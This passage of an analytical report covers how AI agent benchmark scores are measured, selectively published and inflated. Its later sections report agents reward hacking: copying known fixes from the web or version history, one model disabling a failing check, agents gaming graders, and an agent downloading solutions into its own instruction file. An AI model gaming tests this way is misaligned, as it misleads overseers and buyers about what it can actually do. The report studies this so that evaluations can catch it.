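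It is less clear whether stronger models depend less on the harness. Epoch AI thinks the harness matters most for weaker models, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in all three harnesses. But Donahue found no such trend, and the change of harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points even though it was one of the strongest models available at the time.

Small leads deserve little weight. Augment's lead over Claude Code is about 15 of 731 problems. Liu and Han cite ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified whose scores differed by up to 6 points. In one of their own runs, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but over two runs the lead shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

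### The cost of a solved task

Harnesses with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. In Vats and Golev's study, OpenCode had a success rate of 50% with the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, and Goose had 48%. OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens for each task it solved, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000.

The fortyfold figure is probably too high. Goose's total averages roughly 750 tokens per turn, but a harness normally resends the instructions and the growing history every turn, so Goose's count probably leaves out most of this repeated text. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the probable causes of the gap. The gap between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK was only 1.4-fold with one model and 1.8-fold with the other. Tokens are also an imperfect guide to the bill, because model providers charge much less for text they have recently processed.

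Liu and Han calculated costs from list prices. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the most expensive harness cost 3% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved task and OpenCode cost 1.36, but Claude Code's success rate was not detectably higher. Sending less text with each step doesn't always make a harness cheaper. mini-SWE-agent sends the least, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

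### One success in five attempts, or five in five

A tester who runs an agent several times on each task can report two very different numbers. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

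An agent that succeeds 60% of the time can correctly be reported as scoring about 99% or about 8% over five attempts. The first figure is pass@5, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds (1 − 0.4⁵), and the second is pass^5, the chance that all five succeed (0.6⁵).

Pass@k suits a buyer who can easily check the output and discard failures. A software team with good tests can rerun the agent until a fix passes. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, a team that gives up after five tries needs only about 1.65 attempts per task on average. The checks have to be reliable, though. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

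Pass^k suits a buyer who can't check an agent's answers before it acts on them. A shop's refund agent, for example, acts on its first answer, and the shop finds out about a mistake afterwards, if at all. If five customers make the same request, pass^5 is the chance that the agent handles all five correctly. The shop needs the ordinary single-attempt rate to estimate how many of its customers will get the right result.

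The 99% and 8% figures assume that attempts are independent, which isn't true of real agents. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest would score 60% on a single attempt, on pass@5 and on pass^5. Liu and Han's reruns suggest that coding agents are closer to this than to a series of coin tosses. If every task had been equally hard for a given model, two runs at the success rates they observed would have disagreed on more than a quarter of the hard tasks, but the median disagreement was 13%. Buyers should therefore ask for measured values of pass@k or pass^k, because calculating them from an average will usually overstate pass@k and understate pass^k.

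### Whether a vendor-tuned setup is fair

Vendors have a good reason to test with their own settings because their customers use them. ChatGPT and Codex retain the model's reasoning and compact the history, so a score without those features reflects a setup few OpenAI customers would run. A standard harness also contains design choices that suit some models better than others. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one point of dispute is whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

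A vendor may tune the setup to the test. Epoch AI warns of this risk when testers customise the harness for each model. A harness that contains hints about the format of the test questions will raise the score, and others could reproduce that score, but the hints won't help with a customer's own work.

Differences in setup also make scores hard to compare across models. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model, including 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The first comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. In the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. The Decoder's comparison of OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a further problem. The 38.3% is for the public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol also did better in the standard harness (13.3%, against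 7.8% on the leaderboard), so easier games may explain part of its lead.

In his reply to OpenAI, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for the test, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost. He ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. This rule seems sensible, but outsiders can apply it only if the vendor describes its harness in detail.

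Someone choosing between finished products should prefer scores from tests that run each product in its normal setup and take equal care with every competitor. Someone choosing a model to build on needs scores for all the models in the same harness, and ideally in more than one harness, since the ranking can change from one to another. ARC Prize decided in September to report both kinds of result and label each one.

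### What benchmark papers leave out

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two reports that gave nominally the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which to cite. The reports used different harnesses, and one harness had since changed version.

They then audited twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones for tasks without a harness, such as school mathematics problems. They scored each paper from 0 to 1 on how fully it described the benchmark version and tasks, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66.

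None of the eight agent papers reported how many tokens or how much money or time it took to run the agents. None identified its software environment precisely enough for a reader to retrieve the same one later. Only two described the model settings fully enough to meet the audit's standard, and only one gave a full breakdown of failures. Without the number of attempts and the resources used, a reader can't tell whether a score came from one try per task or from a thousand tries with a checker picking the best.

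The audit found omissions but no false statements. That is mildly reassuring about the papers' honesty, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi read the papers without rerunning any tests, so they would not have noticed a wrong score. A single auditor did the scoring and, for two of the agent papers, had only the abstract and the project's public code page. The results also don't carry over directly to vendors' announcements, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi say tend to mention cost more often than academic papers do. To prevent such omissions, they propose that the harness automatically record its version, settings and costs with every run, so that testers have a complete description to publish without extra work.

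## Which results get published

A vendor that runs several tests and publishes only those that went well is reporting selectively. This can mislead buyers even if the vendor describes each published test completely and every number is accurate and reproducible, because the published results together make the product look better than it is. *GardenBench* (2026), which introduces a daily test of language models, cites earlier research for the view that model developers often publish their own evaluations selectively.

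### What a vendor can select

A vendor can make its product look better than a competitor's just by choosing which benchmark results to publish. Suppose it compares two equally good products, its own and a competitor's, on 20 benchmarks. Its own product will score higher on about ten by chance, and if the vendor publishes only those ten results, its product will appear to win every time.

A vendor can also run a benchmark several times, or test several variants of a product, and publish the best result. In April 2025, Meta entered a variant of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. This variant differed from the version Meta had released for download. The operator said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the variant to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the released version to the leaderboard.

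The choice of rivals matters too. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek compares its model with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chinese writing and with Claude Opus 4.6 on office tasks. DeepSeek says it chose Gemini because it was the strongest outside model on Chinese writing in its tests, which is a good reason. On its internal coding tasks, DeepSeek emphasises that its model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 (67% to 47%) and approached Claude Opus 4.5 (70%), though the best score in the table was 80%. DeepSeek collected about 200 of these tasks from its engineers and kept 30 after quality checks. Removing broken tasks is sensible, but readers can't see how the models did on the other 170 or so.

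Finally, a vendor can choose the date. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, describe how a Google model reached the top of Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took over on 21 November. OpenAI could truthfully announce first place, but it held that place for one day. (Vendors choose which customers to feature as well.)

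### The best of ten runs

Suppose a vendor runs the same agent ten times on a benchmark. The scores differ by chance, with a standard error of 2 points, meaning that a run typically lands about 2 points from the agent's true average. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the best of n runs is

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n\,\sigma$$

where μ is the true average, σ is the standard error and c_n is a constant that grows slowly with n. For ten runs it is about 1.54, so the best run is expected to be about 3 points too high.

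| Number of runs | c_n | Expected overstatement if σ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

A standard error of 2 points is realistic for coding agents. Ten runs with that much noise should span about 6 points, which matches the spread Liu and Han cited for ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified. A vendor that compares its best run out of ten with a single run of an equally good rival can therefore expect to score 3 points higher.

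The overstatement disappears if the vendor averages all ten runs, or picks its favourite and then publishes a fresh run.

Choosing among product variants is different, because some variants really are better. If ten variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the test adds a standard error of 2 points, the top score will be about 4.4 points above the variants' average. About half of that gap is real improvement, which customers get if the vendor sells that variant, and the rest is luck.

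### What four developers put in their main tables

Long-context benchmarks test whether a model can find and use information in a very long text. This ability matters for agents because their history grows with every step. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked what four Chinese developers had published by 10 May 2026 about their flagship models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1.

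The researchers looked for seven families of long-context benchmarks and seven agent or coding benchmarks, with 28 possible results of each type. The developers' main results tables contained 20 of the 28 agent and coding results and none of the 28 long-context results. Four long-context results appeared in less prominent tables and were for a base model or a small stand-in model. The other 24 were missing.

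The zero depends on which benchmarks the researchers looked for. DeepSeek's main table includes two other long-context tests, MRCR and CorpusQA. Its model scored 83.5 and 62.0 on them, behind Claude Opus 4.6 (92.9 and 71.7) but ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (76.3 and 53.8). So DeepSeek didn't avoid long-context tests or show only the ones it won.

The missing results would probably have been mixed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues ran their own test of four models, putting a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long text. When the surrounding text was 64,000 tokens of solved problems, three of the models did about equally well in both positions, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro's accuracy was 32 percentage points lower in the middle. When the surrounding problems were unsolved, all four models did worse in the middle, by 18 to 54 points. The test used only 50 problems per condition and is different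 from the seven benchmark families that were counted. It shows that the models had weaknesses missing from the main tables, but not that the developers knew about them and did not disclose them.

### Innocent reasons for a missing score

Developers stop reporting some benchmarks because the tests have become too easy. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics. Several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU, so another high score would add little information. According to the paper, such gaps often reflect a deliberate choice rather than poor performance, but developers may also omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons. The Indian models in the study do best on these two tests, so buyers can't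 compare their strongest results with those of GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

Convention is another innocent reason. Readers want to compare models, so developers tend to report the tests their rivals report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used this overlap to choose benchmarks to audit, keeping those that at least two of five developers had put in their headline tables. Convention could explain much of the contrast between 20 and zero. It can also hide a weakness that all the developers share, since none of them has to explain leaving out a test that the others leave out too.

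A small vendor might plausibly skip a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 because a single run can cost more than $20,000. Cost is a less plausible reason for a large developer. An omission is more suspicious when the vendor reported the benchmark for its previous version and its rivals still report it. The vendor evidently knew how to run the test and thought buyers would care about the result.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

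On Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. The operator, now called Arena, also lets developers test unreleased models under false names.

Singh and colleagues sampled these votes from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta's variants appeared shortly before the release of Llama 4. The NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second. Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of their other variants.

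The researchers measured the benefit by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated larger numbers of variants, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

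Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants and that the difference between the identical copies' scores was within the margin of error. Arena estimates that a developer that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. An unsigned technical note linked to the dispute, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation doesn't separate picking a lucky score from finding a variant that really is better, which the note calls part of a benchmark's purpose.

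The two sides agree more than it seems. The copies' scores had margins of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error was roughly 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable, as Arena said. But a developer that enters two copies and keeps the higher score still gains about 6 points by luck, which was the researchers' point. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants follows from the same arithmetic with a standard error of about 5. More votes shrink the error, so the gain from luck was probably modest for models with thousands of votes and larger for new ones.

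If a vendor chooses the variant whose style Arena's voters like best, collecting new votes does not remove the effect of that choice. The voters do prefer that style, but the same variant may not be the best one for a company that wants its refunds handled correctly.

The researchers and Arena also disagree about who had access to private testing. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs and inferred that Arena had told only some developers about the option. Arena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could use private testing. It had tested nine unreleased models in 2025 for Cohere, the company where several of the paper's authors work.

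Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 18 September 2025 it began marking scores as "preliminary" for models it had tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive. It had originally promised to do this only when more than ten variants were tested in parallel. Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, required developers that wanted a launch score for a model with early access on Arena to confirm in writing that it was identical to the one they would release.

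The researchers mainly recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants. Arena has not adopted this recommendation. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants and withdraw them, and Arena sends the developers the results privately. The researchers also suggested a published limit, such as three variants at a time, but the policy mentions only the limits of Arena's system. These rules matter for agent products too, because Arena opened a separate leaderboard for agents in June 2026.

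Both sides have a commercial interest. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that annualised revenue from this service had more than tripled since December, when it reached $30 million. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft.

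### Why silence should reveal bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that sellers can't gain by hiding bad results from careful buyers. Suppose five vendors have tested their agents on the same tasks and found success rates of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. If all five stay silent, buyers will assume the average, 70%. The vendors with 90% and 80% then do better by publishing. Buyers now know that the silent vendors average 60%, so the one with 70% publishes. The remaining average is 55%, so the one with 60% publishes too. Only the worst vendor is left, and buyers can infer that its success rate is 50% even if it stays silent.

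The argument requires that buyers know which results exist, that results are easy to publish and can be verified, and that buyers are sceptical when a vendor doesn't publish a result. Each condition is only partly met for agent vendors.

Buyers often don't know what a vendor has tested. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence on AI progress, notes that developers' private evaluations and deployment results may be much more extensive than the public record. Buyers' uncertainty is enough to stop the chain of disclosures. If the example also included five equally good vendors that never ran the test, buyers couldn't distinguish them from vendors that were hiding something. The vendors with 60% and 50% could then stay silent, because buyers would credit each of the seven silent vendors with their average of about 66%, which is 16 points more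 than the worst vendor scored.

Buyers can infer more from an unpublished result when they know the vendor has it or could get it. Any large developer could run SWE-bench Verified, for example, and a vendor that charges per resolution must have counted its resolutions.

Publishing an existing result takes almost no effort, though it risks helping competitors. Verifying one is harder. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), most scores for the leading models come from their developers, and independent checks follow weeks to months later. A buyer who signs a contract in launch week has to decide without those checks. Outsiders usually can't check deployment metrics at all, and a vendor with a poor resolution rate can publish a better number by adopting a looser definition, so it may not need to stay silent.

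Experiments suggest that many people aren't sceptical enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a game in which one player had information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others trusted silence too much unless they received repeated feedback. Companies don't buy agents often enough to get much feedback like this, though an experienced purchasing department may do better than the participants did. A VoxEU article that cites the 1981 papers recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means.

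Vendors also present some facts and leave out others. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower lifetime cost. A careful buyer would wonder what other charts the salesman could have shown.

Selective disclosure can help buyers as well. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, modelled companies that choose what to reveal based on what they know about each customer, and showed that both sides can benefit. A hospital would probably rather see an agent's results on medical records than its results on 40 unrelated benchmarks. The benefit to buyers depends partly on competition between sellers and on whether buyers realise that the seller is selecting.

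### What a selected claim is worth

How much a claim should change a buyer's mind depends on how much more often good products make it than poor ones. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that an agent is good, so the odds are 1 to 2. Good products publish an "80%" claim with probability 0.9, and poor ones with probability 0.6. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.5. After seeing the claim, the buyer should multiply the odds by it:

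$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{poor}\mid\text{claim})} = \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{0.9}{0.6} = 0.75$$

Odds of 0.75 to 1 equal a probability of 43%. The claim raises the buyer's confidence by only about 10 percentage points, even though vendors make it for nine out of ten good products. If vendors made such a claim for only 10% of poor products, it would raise the probability to 82%.

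A poor product can reach the advertised score more easily when the vendor chooses which result to publish. Suppose a good product scores at least 80% on 37% of the available tests, and a poor one does so on 17%. If the vendor names one test in advance and the product reaches 80% on it, the likelihood ratio is about 2.2, and the buyer's confidence that the product is good should rise from 33% to 52%. If the vendor can instead run five independent tests and publish the best result, the chance of at least one success is 90% for the good product and 61% for the poor one. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.5, so the evidence is nearly the same strength as the weak evidence in the first example.

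With the same numbers, the absence of a claim would be more informative than a claim. Only 10% of good products would have no published claim, compared with 40% of poor ones, so a buyer who found none should lower the probability that the product is good to 11%. But this holds only if the buyer knows that every vendor ran the test, which is seldom true.

### Results that make the vendor look worse

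Some vendors do publish unflattering results. DeepSeek's main table compares its model with five rivals on 22 tests. Its model leads on three of them and on none of the nine agent tests. It comes last on one, a set of hard exam questions that the models answer using tools. DeepSeek also acknowledges that its model trails Claude Opus 4.5 on the hardest writing requests and still makes trivial coding mistakes. OpenAI and the coding-agent vendor Cursor have published audits of faults in coding benchmarks, and Salesforce published a resolution rate of 63% after advertising one of about 85%.

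A vendor has little reason to invent a result that makes its product look worse, so buyers can trust such results more than equally detailed favorable ones. These results also show that some vendors publish losses as well as wins. But publishing a loss can still serve the vendor. DeepSeek, for example, releases its model's weights openly and promotes the model's efficiency, so it can attract customers by coming close to the most expensive models without beating them. Admitting small weaknesses may also make a vendor's other claims more believable, and a buyer still can't tell whether the vendor left out a larger weakness.

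## Scores inflated by leaked answers and faulty tests

A vendor's scores may be too high even if it describes its setup in full and publishes every result, because the agent may have had access to the answers or the grader may have accepted wrong work. Such scores are often reproducible, but they aren't valid measures of skill.

### Four ways to score too high

Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified reuse bugs that open-source projects have already fixed, and they grade agents with hidden tests that the maintainers wrote for their own fix. An agent can score higher than its skill warrants in four ways:

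- Contamination. The model saw the tasks or their answers in training.
- Answers found during the test. The agent looks up the maintainers' fix on the web or in files that come with the test environment.
- Lenient grading. The tests miss part of the problem, so they accept an incomplete or wrong fix.
- An altered test. The company that submits the agent loosens the rules or gives the agent information about the tasks.

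Reward hacking is the usual name for a model earning its score through a loophole, such as a published answer or a weak grader, instead of doing the intended task. It doesn't require bad intent. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that an ordinary web search may break no rule and still spoil the measurement. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) use the term "solution contamination" for answers found during a test. CAISI notes that this can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model, so the answers can't have been in its training data.

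Graders can also reject correct work, which makes scores too low. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks and found errors in both directions. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied too little. OSWorld, which tests computer use, understated one agent's success on browser tasks by 28 points because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. A buyer who learns only that a benchmark has broken tasks therefore can't tell whether its scores are too high or too low.

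### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI has audited two popular coding benchmarks, and most of the faults it found make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One task was to make a program recognise Python's type hints, but the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task didn't request. In one case, the maintainers had fixed three bugs at once, and the agent is told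 about only one of them but has to pass tests for all three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI reviewed. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so tasks whose tests reject correct work were bound to be overrepresented. About 82 of the tasks were faulty, or 16% of all 500 in the benchmark. That is a minimum, because the engineers didn't review the other 362.

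The sample also leaves out most tasks whose tests accept wrong fixes, because o3 probably passed those tasks every time and so they never entered the audit. Zhu and colleagues cite a study that looked for this fault and found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect fixes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. A team of AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% also refers to all public tasks, and it may be somewhat low because the reviewers didn't look closely at the 445 tasks the filter had passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation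 and named no successor.

OpenAI had something to gain from the benchmark's decline. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro in tests by Artificial Analysis, against 64 to 84 on other benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark in mid-June 2026, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and passed that of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. But OpenAI's estimate of roughly 30 percent has some outside support. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole benchmark, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

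In OpenAI's own figures, lenient tests were the main fault in 4% of all tasks by the AI agents' count and 9% by the engineers'. The other faulty tasks, 23% to 25% of the total, had faults that can make a correct fix fail. An agent relying on skill alone should therefore find it hard to score much above 77%, yet the best model had reached 80.3%. If the reviews are right, that model passed at least some tasks on which correct work often fails. It may have guessed what the tests required, since a broken task isn't always impossible, or it may have already known the answer.

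### Answers learned in training

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a particular new setting in the web framework Django that the task description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning text included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced this setting.

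OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns per task, to see what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of some tasks. Gemini gave the wording of the bug report and the line numbers of the fix when given only a task's ID number. GPT-5 had access to the real fix and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

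The audit is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model remembered, though it did find that models did better on tasks they had seen. Overly strict tests probably increase this advantage. When a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, a weak agent that remembers the fix can pass where a more skilled agent that has never seen the task would usually fail. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible without such knowledge, an uncontaminated agent could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which would leave little room for further gains from skill.

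The same questioning found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But an agent with web access could look the fix up online.

### Answers found during the test

In a 2026 study, the coding-agent vendor Cursor measured how often agents look up answers (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). An AI auditor read the records of 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without seeing which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, Opus found the maintainers' fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history, which the test environment still contained. Of the runs that passed, 63% retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

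Cursor then repeated the tests in a sealed environment, with no version history and no internet access except to install software packages. The table also includes SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open | SWE-bench Pro, sealed | Multilingual, open | Multilingual, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
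| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | fell by less than 1 point | | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Sealing the environment lowered Opus 4.8's score by 14 points, which is a better estimate of how far the score overstated its skill than the 63% of passing runs that retrieved a fix. Those runs made up about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1%), so a 14-point drop means Opus could have fixed about three-quarters of those bugs without looking up the answer. The estimate may be slightly too high, since the sealed agent also lost access to online documentation that a programmer would normally use.

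Looking up answers also exaggerated progress from one model to the next. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual in the open environment but by only 6.0 in the sealed one, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost only 1 to 4 points on the same benchmark in the sealed environment, so newer models don't all gain equally from open access.

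Jain gives two limits in footnotes. Cursor's copies of the test environments were made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later version history, so testers with newer copies should see less copying from that source. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt, because agents tried to look up answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Jain doesn't give an error rate for the AI auditor, which makes the 63% less certain than the drops in score.

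Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. Its Composer model competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and Jain's article recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But the article also reports that Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, 20.7 points, and that Cursor doesn't treat Composer's standard score on that benchmark as reliable, which suggests that Cursor wasn't only trying to embarrass its rivals.

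Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, also reported in May 2026 that Claude models were reading the known fix in SWE-bench Pro's version history, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. Artificial Analysis said it dropped SWE-bench Pro because of copied fixes. In at least one of the tests it uses now, an attempt scores zero if the agent looked up the original fix, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

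A vendor could validly claim that its agent, with web access, resolves 87% of old public bugs, since a good programmer also searches for an existing fix before writing a new one. But the result won't transfer to a company's private code, because nobody has published fixes for the bugs in it.

### How often agents take shortcuts

Cursor's 63% is far above the rates CAISI found in 2025, when it searched its old test records with an AI tool and had people confirm each case of successful cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of runs passed because the agent had looked up newer code, and at least 0.2% because it had gamed the grader. OpenAI's o4-mini passed one task by disabling a failing check instead of fixing the cause. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found published solutions three times and o3 once. The highest rate, at least 4.8%, was on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench,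 a security benchmark. Some agents got credit there for exploiting a specific weakness when they had only overloaded the target server.

Attempts were much more common than successes. For example, every model that CAISI checked for guessing had tried it on at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed right. The low rates may therefore partly reflect the models' limited ability. They came from models such as GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4. Shortcuts may have become a large problem only with later models, which would fit Cursor's finding that Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from open access.

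The test setup matters as well. Shao and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese technology company Tencent, audited 2,385 runs from a range of agent benchmarks, most of them by Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro they checked only runs they thought suspicious and confirmed a misleading score in 14 of 130 (10.8%). The gap between this rate and Cursor's 63% is hard to explain unless the prompts, the effort setting, the available files or the standard of proof differed a lot. A buyer shouldn't apply Cursor's percentage to another vendor's score on the same benchmark.

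Frontier Science, a set of research problems based on published papers, had the highest rate of misleading scores in that audit. Of 494 passing runs by GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, 67% had a misleading score, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. In a subset of these tasks, removing access to the source lowered the average score by 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1.

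At the other extreme, the auditors found no misleading scores in five sets of tasks, four of which were Tencent's internal tests. Private tasks have fewer published answers to find, but Tencent was also judging its own work here. In a trial, the audit's AI judge missed 9 of 38 known cases of copying, so the true rates may be higher than those reported.

### When a company alters the test

Terminal-Bench's organisers distinguish reward hacking by a model from cheating by a submitter. They define cheating as changing the benchmark to give an agent an advantage, or giving the agent information about specific tasks. In a notice about their leaderboard, they named the products OB-1, Pilot and ForgeCode.

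OpenBlock advertised first place for its agent OB-1, with a score of 59.0%, in September 2025. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) then reported that OpenBlock had given OB-1 thirty minutes for every task, although most tasks allow five. OpenBlock said it hadn't known this was against the rules, and the organisers believed it had acted in good faith. OB-1 returned to first place after a run with the correct limits, so the extra time hadn't decided its rank. More seriously, Terminal-Bench also found that OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program file. The organisers removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

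QuantFlow, the maker of Pilot, had uploaded each task's tests along with its agent. It said this happened by accident when it adapted its internal testing code for the official submission. The organisers removed Pilot and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several runs, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The organisers list this as cheating but applied their penalty for reward hacking, a score of zero for the affected runs. Their notice doesn't include an explanation from ForgeCode or state how far its overall score fell. ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter* has a banner advertising first place with 81.8%, and a summary of the article from March 2026 says the company's benchmark work "generalized across models rather than overfitting to one run".

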